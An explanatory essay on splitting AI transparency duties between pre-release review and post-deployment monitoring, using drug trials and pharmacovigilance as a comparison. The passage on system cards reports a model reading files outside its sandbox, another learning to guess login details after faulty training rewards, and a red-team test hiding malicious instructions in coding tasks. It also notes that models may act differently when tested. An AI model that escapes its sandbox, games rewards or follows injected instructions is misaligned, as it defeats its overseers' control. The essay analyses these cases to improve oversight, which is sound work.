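# Dividing AI transparency obligations between pre-release review and post-deployment monitoring

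## Transparency duties and the two stages at which they can be checked

A transparency obligation is a duty to document an AI system, to make its workings open to inspection, or to give reasons for its outputs. A developer's compliance can be checked at two stages. The developer, an outside assessor or a regulator may carry out a pre-release review before the system reaches its users. Post-deployment monitoring means collecting and analysing evidence while people use the system. Drug regulation has had a similar division for decades, with manufacturers running trials before a medicine goes on sale and regulators, doctors and patients watching for harm afterwards.

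Suppose a bank wants to use a machine-learning model to decide loan applications. Before launch, the bank can record which data the model learned from, measure its error rates on past applicants and have an outside assessor test it. It can explain a refusal to a particular applicant only after the model has processed her file, because the reason depends on her income, her payment history and the version of the model running that day.

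Reviewers can also check some facts about the model's general behaviour only once it is in use. In *Safe beyond sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2024) note that an AI system's performance may change in a new context or when it is connected to another tool, such as a web browser, and that many uses are impossible to anticipate. In the bank's case, loan officers might start to treat the model's score as final, or a rival lender's closure might bring in applicants of a kind that rarely appears in the bank's past records.

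### Documentation, interpretability and explanation

Documentation describes the system as a whole, covering its purpose, training data, test results and known limits. An assessor can read the bank's documents before launch and see whether anything is missing. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists what such a record might contain for a generative model, including the fine-tuning data, the reasons for choosing particular data, and information about the workers whose feedback shaped the model. Developers may withhold some of this for reasons of intellectual property, consent or privacy. Documentation also goes out of date, since a description of the March version may be wrong about the June version.

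Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to find out what produces its behaviour. An assessor doing this work for the bank might check whether the model has built an internal stand-in for an applicant's ethnicity from postcodes and shopping habits. This inspection can begin before anyone applies for a loan, because the model's weights (the numbers set by training) exist before launch. However, Solaiman points out that when a model runs on the developer's own servers, users can usually do little beyond simple probing, which means sending an input and reading the output. This lets an assessor test the model's behaviour but not inspect its internal computations.

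An explanation is an account, given to a person, of why a system produced a particular output or decision. For complex models, separate software often generates this account after the decision. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, describes such accounts as approximations of the model's reasoning that are not guaranteed to be accurate and become less reliable as the model grows more complex. A bank could therefore give every refused applicant a fluent reason without anyone knowing whether it matched the computation. The bank could also have complete documentation and a careful study of the model's internals but no explanation to give the applicant.

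Meeting one of these duties does not fulfill the others, and a law that requires only "transparency" does not specify which of them the bank must meet or when.

### Explaining a system in advance and a decision afterwards

Legal scholars drew a version of this distinction before the current generation of AI models existed. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) separate explanations by subject and by timing. Their reading of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation remains in dispute, but their analysis of what "explanation" can mean is separate from that dispute.

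An explanation may cover *system functionality*, meaning the system's logic, purpose and expected consequences, or a *specific decision*, meaning the reasons and individual circumstances behind one result. It may come before the decision (*ex ante*) or after it (*ex post*). An *ex post* explanation can cover either subject, but an *ex ante* explanation can normally cover only system functionality, because nobody can give the reasons for a specific decision that the system has not yet made.

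Wachter and colleagues illustrate this with credit scoring. Before any decision, the provider can tell an applicant which types of data the system considers, that its purpose is to assign a credit score, and that lenders may use the score to set her interest rate. After the decision, the provider can repeat all that and add her score, the data that counted in her case, and the weight each item carried.

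They make an exception for simple or linear models that the provider discloses in full, because people can in principle predict the reasons for those models' decisions in advance. Suppose the bank's model awards two points for every £1,000 of income, deducts 15 points for each missed payment, and approves anyone with at least 40 points. An applicant who earns £25,000 and has missed one payment scores 50 − 15 = 35. She can work out before applying that the bank will refuse her, and that it would have accepted her with a clean payment record. If the bank used a large neural network instead and published every weight, she could at best run her own file through the model and learn the decision early, without a reason she could understand.

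So the stage at which a bank can meet a duty to give reasons depends partly on the model it chooses. A regulator could make the reasons available before release by requiring simple, published models, but more complex models are often more accurate, so this could reduce accuracy.

The distinction is of limited use for monitoring because it concerns only what the provider can tell one person about one decision. If the model wrongly refuses self-employed applicants twice as often as salaried ones, each refusal may come with an accurate explanation, but no applicant will be able to see the pattern from their own explanation. Finding it requires records from many decisions, the kind of evidence that drug regulators learned to collect.

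### How drug regulation divides the work

Before approval, a drug goes through three phases of human trials. In phase I, researchers give it to a small group, often of healthy volunteers, to find tolerable doses and see how the body handles it. In phase II, they give it to patients who have the condition, looking for early evidence that it works and for common side effects. In phase III, they test it in a larger group of patients, usually assigning them at random to the drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo or an existing treatment. The manufacturer submits the results to a regulator, for instance the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether the benefits justify the risks for a stated use.

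Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment and prevention of harm from medicines, chiefly after approval. Patients, clinicians and manufacturers report adverse events to databases. An adverse event is a harmful occurrence after someone has used a product, whether or not the product caused it. Regulators use the reports to change a drug's label or, in some cases, to take it off the market. This system exists because trials are too small to reveal every harm. They generally enrol no more than 3,000 people, according to *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024). The same article gives an average of more than 1,300 drug recalls a year, but that number is a poor measure of what trials miss, because the FDA counts as a recall any removal or correction of a marketed product that it considers in breach of the law.

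*Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI systems while they run, recommends drug surveillance as the model for monitoring AI capabilities because it examines the deployed system "as actually used" rather than as approved. It lists reporting to a regulator as another advantage, because the evidence does not have to pass through a company that might prefer to suppress it.

The comparison fails in two ways. A drug has a stable chemical composition, whereas an AI system changes with updates and behaves differently in different surroundings, as *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) cautions. The results of a phase III trial still apply to the pill that a pharmacist dispenses five years later, but the results of a pre-release test of the bank's model may apply only to software that the bank has since replaced.

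The other difference concerns mechanism. Researchers can establish that a drug is effective without knowing how it works, and Balendran and colleagues observe that the precise mechanisms of some widely prescribed drugs remain unknown or poorly understood. They see this as a similarity, since both drugs and AI systems can be black boxes. But it also limits how far drug regulation can guide transparency duties. Drug regulation offers a long-tested method for learning what a product does to people, before and after sale. It offers much less guidance on when to require an explanation of why the product has those effects, as interpretability and explanation requirements do.

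### Algorithmovigilance and its five practices

Peter Embi, a physician and specialist in health informatics, gave the name "algorithmovigilance" to the extension of drug safety monitoring to algorithms. *Algorithmovigilance* (2019), a news item from the Regenstrief Institute, which Embi then led, reports a panel under that title in December 2019. Embi there defined the term as the systematic monitoring of algorithms to evaluate and respond to their health effects, whether or not anyone expected them. Writers, including Balendran and colleagues, usually credit the term to a commentary that Embi published in *JAMA Network Open* in 2021.

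At a conference described in Healthcare Innovation's *Does Healthcare Need an Algorithmovigilance Movement?*, Embi said that even phase III testing on thousands of people is small relative to some uses of a product, and that adverse events go unnoticed unless someone tracks them. In a statement that the Regenstrief Institute released with the 2021 commentary, Embi gave a further reason specific to software: an algorithm's performance changes with different data, settings and interactions with people, so a helpful tool can become harmful. *Enabling Effectiveness, Safety, and Equity via Algorithmovigilance* (Embi, 2024) describes a Vanderbilt system that puts the idea into practice by combining a monitoring dashboard with adverse event reports and a team to respond to them.

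Balendran and colleagues developed the analogy in more detail, proposing a counterpart in healthcare AI for each of five pharmacovigilance practices.

| Practice | For drugs | Proposed for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation after approval | Safety studies in larger and more varied populations; periodic safety reports | Validation on data from other periods, hospitals and clinical settings; studies of the effect on staff and patients |
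| Case reporting | Reports from patients, clinicians and manufacturers, with dose, batch number and other medicines taken | Reports from anyone in contact with the system, with software version, data processing and the sequence of events |
| Data standardisation | A common medical vocabulary and a common report format | Common terms for data, model specifications and test methods |
| Causality assessment | Stopping the drug or giving it again, to see whether the reaction stops or returns | Reproducing the error, then testing components separately to find the source |
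| Dissemination of known harms | A product summary for doctors and a leaflet for patients | Similar documents with results for patient subgroups, and a public database |

The article makes these proposals by analogy and tests none of them on an AI system. Even so, they show that the two stages depend closely on each other. A case report that names the software version helps an investigator only if the developer has documented what changed between versions. The leaflet for patients begins before release, listing the populations on which the developer tested the system, and grows as reports come in. *Compliance-by-Design in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* recommends that developers write the monitoring plan before deployment, with baseline performance, alert thresholds, named responsible people and criteria for withdrawing the system. A reviewer can then check the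 plan before launch, although the monitoring itself happens afterwards.

### Release as a series of steps

A drug's approval gives regulators a fairly clear line between the periods before and after release, but AI developers seldom have one. Solaiman describes six levels of access, from least to most open: fully closed systems, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable models and fully open models. A model can move between these levels. In 2019, OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, studying possible harms between releases.

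Use begins even earlier inside the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its public launch. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April and gave access to a small set of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic had no plan at that time for general commercial release.

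Whether evidence comes from before or after release depends on which step counts as release: internal use, limited access, general availability, or the publication of downloadable weights. Logs from employees' use are collected after internal deployment but before public release, so they are post-deployment evidence for the first step and pre-release evidence for the second. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks revealed failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, then built new evaluations before restoring it to a limited group. The company's later account of its safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), covers research, internal deployment and external deployment in that order, under separate headings.

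Internal use is an imperfect guide to what will happen after public release, though. Delaney and colleagues note that employees may work with variants that lack the usual safety filters, and their models often have access to proprietary code and training infrastructure that no customer would see. A month without incidents inside the company is weak evidence that a model will be safe with millions of public users, and some of the risks of internal use never arise outside the company.

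The step that triggers a transparency duty also determines who must comply. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), legal obligations attach mainly when a developer releases a system externally. Newer rules in California, New York and the EU address internal use to some extent, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds that existing frameworks leave open what developers must disclose about it. This gap matters most for models that are never released. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a provider may use a model internally for its entire lifetime, perhaps to help build its successors. A transparency duty triggered by public release would never apply to such a model.

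The developer also does not always control the order of release stages. In 2022, Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later. Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, which shortened the period in which the company could monitor how people used the model and still withdraw it.

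## What drug trials can and cannot show before approval

A drug trial can reveal a harm only if the harm happens to someone in the trial. A trial with a few thousand participants will almost certainly include cases of a common side effect and none of a very rare one. Statisticians can calculate how rare a side effect must be for a trial of a given size to be likely to miss it. A trial's findings also depend on who takes part, for how long and under what conditions, and enrolling more patients on the same terms would not help with those limits.

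### The rule of three

Suppose a drug causes a certain harm in a proportion p of the people who take it, and one patient's outcome does not affect another's. Each patient avoids the harm with probability 1 − p, so all n patients in a trial avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

If researchers see no cases, they cannot conclude that p is zero. They can, however, ask how large p could be before a trial without a single case would be surprising. Statisticians usually draw that line at a probability of 5%, which gives:

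(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and:

p ≈ 3/n

According to the rule of three, if n independent trials show no event, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the exact 95% limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The difference matters only in very small studies. With seven patients, the exact limit is 35% and the approximation is 43%.

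*Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) reports that for new medicines in the EU, the median n, the number of people studied before approval, was 1,787 for ordinary medicines and 333 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases. If none of the 1,787 people suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be 3/1,787, or about 1 in 600. If a million patients then took the drug, nearly 1,700 of them could suffer the harm. For the 333 people, the limit is about 1 in 110.

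If a drug harms 1 person in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one case among 1,787 trial participants is 1 − 0.9999^1,787, or about 16%. A company would have to study about 30,000 people to raise that chance to 95%.

| People studied | Highest plausible rate if nobody suffers the harm | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 harm at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 333 (median for orphan medicines) | about 1 in 110 | 3% |
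| 1,787 (median for ordinary medicines) | about 1 in 600 | 16% |
| 9,772 (median for vaccines) | about 1 in 3,300 | 62% |
| 30,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | 95% |

These figures may overstate how well trials can detect slow-developing harms. Bouwman and colleagues counted everyone who received at least one dose, but far fewer people may have taken the medicine for long enough to suffer such a harm. The formula also uses only the number of patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who combine studies, recommends also asking of any report of zero events how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm and how long they followed the patients.

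A drug can also greatly increase the risk of a rare harm even if its trial finds no cases. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, give the example of a trial that follows 6,000 patients for six months and finds no liver failure. That is 3,000 person-years, so the upper limit on the rate is 1 case per 1,000 person-years. If liver failure normally occurs once per 100,000 person-years, the drug could increase the risk almost a hundredfold and still be consistent with the trial's result.

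Common harms are hard to detect for a different reason, which is that they also occur in patients who don't take the drug, so researchers must show that the drug causes additional cases. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug. A pooled analysis of trials linked it to a 43% increase in the odds of a heart attack, from a starting rate of about 36 per 10,000 patients. A single trial would need about 30,000 patients on the drug and 30,000 in the comparison group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of that size.

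### How many patients companies study

The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995) contains the main international standard for how many people should take a drug before approval. This is the E1 guideline of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree common requirements. ICH E1 covers drugs for the long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening. It recommends that companies study about 1,500 people in total, with 300 to 600 of them treated for six months and 100 for a year.

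Under the guideline, companies should be able to describe harms that affect about 1% of patients within three months, but regulators do not expect trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. The guideline also gives a reason for following 100 patients for a year. If none of them has a serious adverse event in that time, the true yearly rate is probably no higher than 3%, by the rule of three with n = 100. Duijnhoven and colleagues and Bouwman and colleagues both write that the guideline gives no reason for its long-term patient numbers, but it does give this one.

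To compare practice with the guideline, Bouwman and colleagues examined the public assessment reports for all 498 medicines with a new active substance that the EU approved through its central procedure between 2011 and 2023. Of these, 322 were ordinary medicines and 176 were orphan medicines. About half of the 498 had been tested on fewer than 1,000 people before approval.

Among the 154 ordinary medicines for long-term use, 83 (54%) met the six-month recommendation and 113 (73%) met the twelve-month one. Among the 101 orphan medicines for long-term use, only one met the six-month recommendation and seven met the twelve-month one. ICH E1 accepts smaller numbers of patients when few people have the disease, so the orphan result is less alarming than it looks.

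The figure of 54% may be too low because it counts medicines with missing data as falling short of the recommendation. For 57 of the 154 medicines, the researchers found no usable six-month number, in some cases because the assessment report gave only the total years of treatment across all patients. Among the 97 medicines with a usable number, 83 (86%) met the recommendation.

This affects the paper's comparison with the previous decade. Bouwman and colleagues conclude that the share of long-term medicines below the threshold rose from 20% to 46%. They took the earlier figure from a study of approvals between 2000 and 2010 by Duijnhoven and colleagues, who had counted missing data as compliance. If medicines with missing data are left out of both studies, the share with at least 300 patients treated for six months fell from 92% (72 of 78) to 86% (83 of 97), a much smaller change.

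The total number of people studied fell more clearly. The median was about 1,900 in 2011 and generally stayed below 900 from 2017 onwards. But these figures combine ordinary and orphan medicines, and Bouwman and colleagues attribute the fall partly to a growing share of treatments for rare diseases and narrowly defined groups of patients. For ordinary medicines alone, the median rose only slightly between the two studies, from 1,708 to 1,787. An earlier British study, which Duijnhoven and colleagues cite, found a median of 1,480 for successful applications in the late 1980s.

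The typical trial programme for an ordinary medicine has grown only a little in three decades, while regulators have approved more medicines with small programmes. Some of these receive conditional approval, which requires the company to complete further studies after the medicine goes on sale. By one measure, American approvals also rest on less evidence than before. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of studies supporting each new drug has fallen steadily since 2016.

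### Harms that come to light after approval

With trials of this size, regulators should expect to learn of some serious harms only after approval. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) measured how often this happens in the United States. The study followed all 222 new drugs and biologics (medicines made from living organisms) that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, until February 2017. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, FDA safety communications, and new boxed warnings, which are the most prominent warnings on an American drug label.

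They found 123 such events: 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings and 59 safety communications. The events affected 71 products, or 32% of those studied. The median time from approval to a product's first event was 4.2 years.

Some critics took the result as evidence that review had failed. Entis (2017), reporting on the study, quotes Michael Carome of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who thought the FDA had moved too far towards speed. Two of the study's findings support this view. Products with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early evidence of benefit, had 2.2 times the rate of later safety events, and products approved close to the FDA's deadline had 1.9 times the rate. Joseph Ross, who co-wrote the study, thought the results suggested that persistently hurried review could endanger patients.

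But products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many events as others, so speed alone does not explain the pattern. The quickest reviews may have involved the most straightforward applications. Ross told The Hospitalist that the safety communications were a sign of the FDA doing its job. Only 3 of the 123 events were withdrawals, and in the other 120 the FDA gave doctors and patients new information about a product that stayed on sale.

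The total number of safety events cannot settle the matter, because careless review and diligent surveillance would both increase it. A low total could mean that the drugs were safe or that nobody was looking for problems. Downing told Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, that the analysis could not show whether regulators were finding the right number of events.

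The total also depends on what researchers count. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs (69%), but most of these actions were additions to the label's "warnings and precautions" section, which Downing and colleagues did not count.

How quickly regulators act is a better indicator of how well surveillance works. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, extended the American data to 560 approvals from 2001 to 2019. During that period, a 2007 law gave the FDA more power over drugs already on sale. Among products with a safety action in their first five years, the median time to that action fell from 3.1 years before the law took effect to 1.8 years afterwards. This suggests faster detection, but the researchers found no statistically significant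 difference in timing when they compared all the products and adjusted for their characteristics.

To judge the review itself, we have to ask whether a reasonable trial would have found each harm. The EU approved ingenol mebutate (Picato), a gel for the skin condition actinic keratosis, in 2012 after the company had tested it on 1,165 people, none of whom used it for more than three days. It left the market in 2020 because of a link with skin cancer. Of the 42 withdrawn medicines in Bouwman and colleagues' data, it was the only one withdrawn for safety reasons. Testing the gel on 100,000 people would not have revealed the cancers if the researchers had followed each person for only a few weeks.

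### Limits that a larger trial would share

Rofecoxib, which the American company Merck sold as Vioxx, is the best-known example of a drug with a common harm that emerged late. It relieved arthritis pain and was meant to cause less stomach damage than older painkillers. American and European regulators approved it in 1999. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues report in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (2026) that more than 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it in September 2004.

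The withdrawal followed the APPROVe trial, which compared rofecoxib with a placebo and found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients. That is almost ten times the 1-in-600 rate that a median-sized trial programme can rule out, so the rule of three does not explain the delay.

Drug trials can miss a risk partly because they are too short. In the APPROVe trial, the increase in risk with rofecoxib appeared after 18 months of treatment. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used the records of British general practitioners and found no clear increase among patients who had taken the drug continuously for three months or less, but a 28% increase among those who had taken it for three to six months. The two studies differ on when the risk began to rise, but by either account a trial lasting a few weeks would have missed it.

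The researchers also suggest that rofecoxib may have caused 1.3 million additional cardiovascular events worldwide, roughly the excess risk in APPROVe multiplied by 80 million users. This estimate is probably too high, because many of those users would have taken the drug only briefly.

An AI test set made up of single questions or short sessions has the same weakness. It cannot show failures that develop over days of work on one task, or after users have relied on the system for months. The failures that OpenAI discovered only during limited internal use of a long-running model may have been of this kind.

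Trials also exclude some patients. Whitstock, Pearce and colleagues (2011), in *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data*, examined reports of 14 rofecoxib trials that were available before Australia began to subsidise the drug in 2001. The trials of osteoarthritis patients had excluded people with high blood pressure, severe angina, heart failure or a recent stroke. Using health records from Western Australia, the researchers found that most people aged 65 and over with arthritis had a major illness that the trials had excluded.

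Whitstock and colleagues argue that such a comparison before release would have warned doctors about the patients most at risk. It would certainly have shown them where evidence was missing. But the exclusions cannot fully explain why the harm went undetected, since the excess in APPROVe occurred among patients with no history of cardiovascular disease. In the British records, too, the increase was statistically clear only in patients without such a history. A longer trial could therefore have found the harm even among the healthier patients the researchers admitted.

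An AI test set can likewise omit a group of users or cases, such as speakers of a minority language. If a bank's records contain hardly any self-employed applicants, testing the model on another million applications from the same records will reveal little about how it treats self-employed people.

Patients also often take several drugs at once. The rofecoxib trials excluded people on various heart and circulation medicines, including drugs that prevent blood clots, but such combinations were common in ordinary practice. Among the British rofecoxib users whom Moslemzadeh and colleagues selected as controls, 32% had recently taken diuretics, 18% aspirin and 22% another anti-inflammatory painkiller. For an AI system, the equivalents are the tools, databases and other AI systems that customers connect to it. A developer may test the model alone, or with each tool separately, and miss a failure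 that occurs only when two tools are used together. Twenty tools can form 190 pairs, not counting larger combinations.

Supervision also makes a trial safer than ordinary use. Trial staff set the dose, see patients at regular intervals and can stop the treatment if something looks wrong. ICH E1 calls for long-term data at the dose doctors are meant to prescribe, which reveals little about patients who take more. Outside trials, researchers may not even know the dose. Where the British records did not specify one, Moslemzadeh and colleagues had to assume that patients took the tablets as needed. Professional testers of AI systems likewise tend to write clear instructions and check the answers, while a hurried loan officer may do neither.

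A final difficulty concerns the comparison group. Merck's VIGOR trial, which it submitted to the FDA in June 2000, after approval, compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this class of drugs, records that rofecoxib roughly halved the number of serious stomach and gut injuries, but that more patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks. The rates were 0.5% and 0.1%, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*

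Because no patients received a placebo, the trial could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. Its authors suggested the latter. ICH E1 had already cautioned that a comparison with another active drug does not directly show how often an event occurs without treatment.

The evidence was also incomplete. *Relato seletivo de reações adversas renais relacionadas aos inibidores seletivos da ciclo-oxigenase-2*, a Brazilian study of selective reporting, notes that the data submitted to the journal omitted three further heart attacks, all in the rofecoxib group. The drug's label did not warn about heart attacks and strokes until April 2002, and the placebo comparison in APPROVe came more than two years later. An AI developer creates a similar ambiguity by reporting only that a new model makes fewer dangerous errors than its predecessor, because that comparison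 does not show how often either model makes them.

Data from ordinary use could have resolved the question sooner. Moslemzadeh and colleagues compared each patient's use of rofecoxib in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use in earlier periods. British records from the first two years after the drug's launch were enough for this method to detect an increase in risk. A second method, which compared patients who had one of these events with similar patients who had not, needed three years of data. However, the researchers knew which harm to look for, while a regulator in 2001 would have had to choose it from many possibilities.

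### A one-in-a-million failure in an AI test

AI developers can run more tests than drug companies can, because a test conversation costs little and puts no patient at risk. But developers may also release a system to far more people than take most drugs, so even much rarer failures matter.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million, and the developer tests it on 10,000 conversations before release. There is about a 1% chance that the failure appears even once. If the developer sees no failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 for the failure rate, which is 300 times the true rate. If the public then has 20 million conversations a day with the chatbot, about 20 people will receive dangerous advice on the first day.

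The developer would need about 3 million test conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure before release, unless it used a method that extrapolates from smaller tests. Someone would also have to recognise the failure among those conversations. An automated checker that wrongly flagged one in every thousand harmless conversations would produce about 3,000 false alarms alongside roughly three real failures.

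The calculation also assumes that each conversation is drawn independently from the conversations real users will have. If the developer produced the 3 million by rewording 1,000 prompts, those conversations might provide little more information about rare failures than the original 1,000.

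## Documentation and inspection of a model's internals before release

No developer can run enough tests to see every one-in-a-million failure. If reviewers understood how a model produces its outputs, they might find the cause of a failure inside the model before the failure occurs. Scholars disagree about whether regulators should require such understanding before release, and part of the disagreement is about how medicine handles drugs whose effects nobody can fully explain.

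### Should release depend on knowing how a system works?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London argues that hospitals should judge a diagnostic system by how accurately it performs a defined task, even if no one can explain how it works. Doctors similarly prescribed aspirin for decades before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism remains uncertain, because they have evidence that the drugs work. London also argues that insisting on an explainable system could mean less accurate diagnoses for patients.

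The argument depends on the premise that a trial can show whether a treatment works even when nobody knows why it works, and medical history supports this. London adds that theories about mechanisms often turn out to be wrong. In the 1980s, for instance, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo.

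With AI, it is harder to assume that a product will work in ordinary use as it did in the trial, because a language model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. London was writing mainly about medical systems with a narrow task, such as reading a scan, and wanted hospitals to validate each system for its specific use. Hospitals can do that for a scan reader, but a public chatbot has too many uses for anyone to validate them all.

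The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin takes a stricter view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. An interpretable model here is one that people can read directly, such as a bank's published points table for loans.

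Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black-box model must be wrong in some cases, since an explanation that matched the model perfectly would make the model unnecessary. She also denies that simple models are generally less accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. COMPAS may use more than 130 pieces of information, but on data from Florida, a model with three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well.

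The evidence for Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for tables of data with meaningful columns, such as a bank's, and much weaker for general-purpose language models. Nobody has built a model that people can read directly and that writes code or answers questions as well as a large neural network, so her rule would not stop a developer from releasing such a network.

To apply the rule to a bank, someone must also decide what "equally well" means. Suppose a points table correctly predicts repayment for 88.0% of past applicants and a neural network for 88.3%. On 100,000 applications, the difference is 300 correct predictions. A bank that prefers its neural network also has little reason to search hard for a simple alternative. Rudin's milder proposal, which addresses this, is that anyone introducing a black box should report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. A reviewer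 can check such a report before launch.

Rudin's rule doesn't require giving up accuracy, so it conflicts with London's position less than it first appears to. They differ over what to do when a readable model is as accurate as an unreadable one. Rudin would then require the readable model, partly because it lets people spot errors such as a mistyped criminal record. When a large model has no readable alternative, reviewers have to rely on documents, behavioural tests and a partial view of the model's internals.

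### What a reviewer can check in the documents

| Record | What a reviewer can check before launch | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Whether the developer names its data sources and filters, and whether samples of the data match | What the model learned from the data |
| Tests | Whether another team gets the same result on the same version | Behaviour under other conditions |
| Intended use | Whether the tests cover the permitted uses, users and languages | Uses that customers invent |
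| Known limits | Whether the developer reports failures and gaps in its tests | Gaps that nobody has noticed |
| Versions | Whether each result names the model version, settings and safeguards | Changes after launch |
| Logs | Whether an investigator can reconstruct a trial case from them | Whether staff will keep and read them |

Large developers publish much of this in a system card, which reports their tests of a model and their reasons for releasing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long but describes the training data in about a paragraph. It lists public internet material, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. This list is too general for an outsider to check. The card describes the company's tests in far more detail.

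Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. When a request to Fable 5.1 involves a sensitive subject such as cybersecurity, an automatic filter may pass it to an older model. This complicated a test that Anthropic reports, in which the security firm Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in coding tasks. The attacks succeeded in 9.26% of attempts on Fable 5.1, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, had answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests, and none of those attacks succeeded.

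If the log recorded only the product's name, an investigator would therefore have blamed the wrong model. A reviewer can test for this before launch by sending a request that triggers the filter and asking the developer to identify from the logs alone which model replied. The log should also record settings. Gray Swan found that some runs it had labelled "without thinking" for earlier cards had used extended reasoning, because a default setting had changed.

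Old records also help when a new problem appears. An outside partner of Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in one of thousands of trials. The partner then searched its earlier results and found that the previous model, Fable 5, had done the same. Training records can also reveal a problem's cause. Some exercises that taught Mythos 5.1 to operate a computer accidentally rewarded it for guessing login details, and it began to do so in other exercises. Anthropic audited the whole set and removed the faulty exercises from later training runs.

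An accurate document may still leave things out. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, access to many internal discussions and asked it to review a draft of the card's chapter on alignment, which covers whether the model acts as its developer intends. Mythos 5 judged the draft accurate but listed omissions, including two observations related to the sandbox incident. Anthropic replied that it needed a third party's approval to describe them and considered them less worrying. A developer's own model is a poor substitute for an independent auditor, but this review showed that agreements with outside testers can keep findings out of a card.

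Outside reviews also have limits. Before Claude Mythos 5.2 was released in November, the evaluation group METR (2026) assessed how well the model could carry out AI research. METR had access to the model's inputs and outputs but not its internals, and Anthropic provided more information in a questionnaire and an interview. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. The observations dated from 23 September, about seven weeks before publication, and concerned a version that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early".

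Reviewers can also ask the developer to state in advance which result would change its decision. In Anthropic's tests for biological risk, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for an earlier model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the model did not cross the company's next risk threshold but cannot tell what number would have crossed it.

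### How researchers inspect a model's internals

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. A developer can record these numbers, but they are hard to interpret because a concept usually affects many of them, and each one also plays a part in many other concepts.

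Researchers often begin by searching for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to something recognisable. They may train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation h as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

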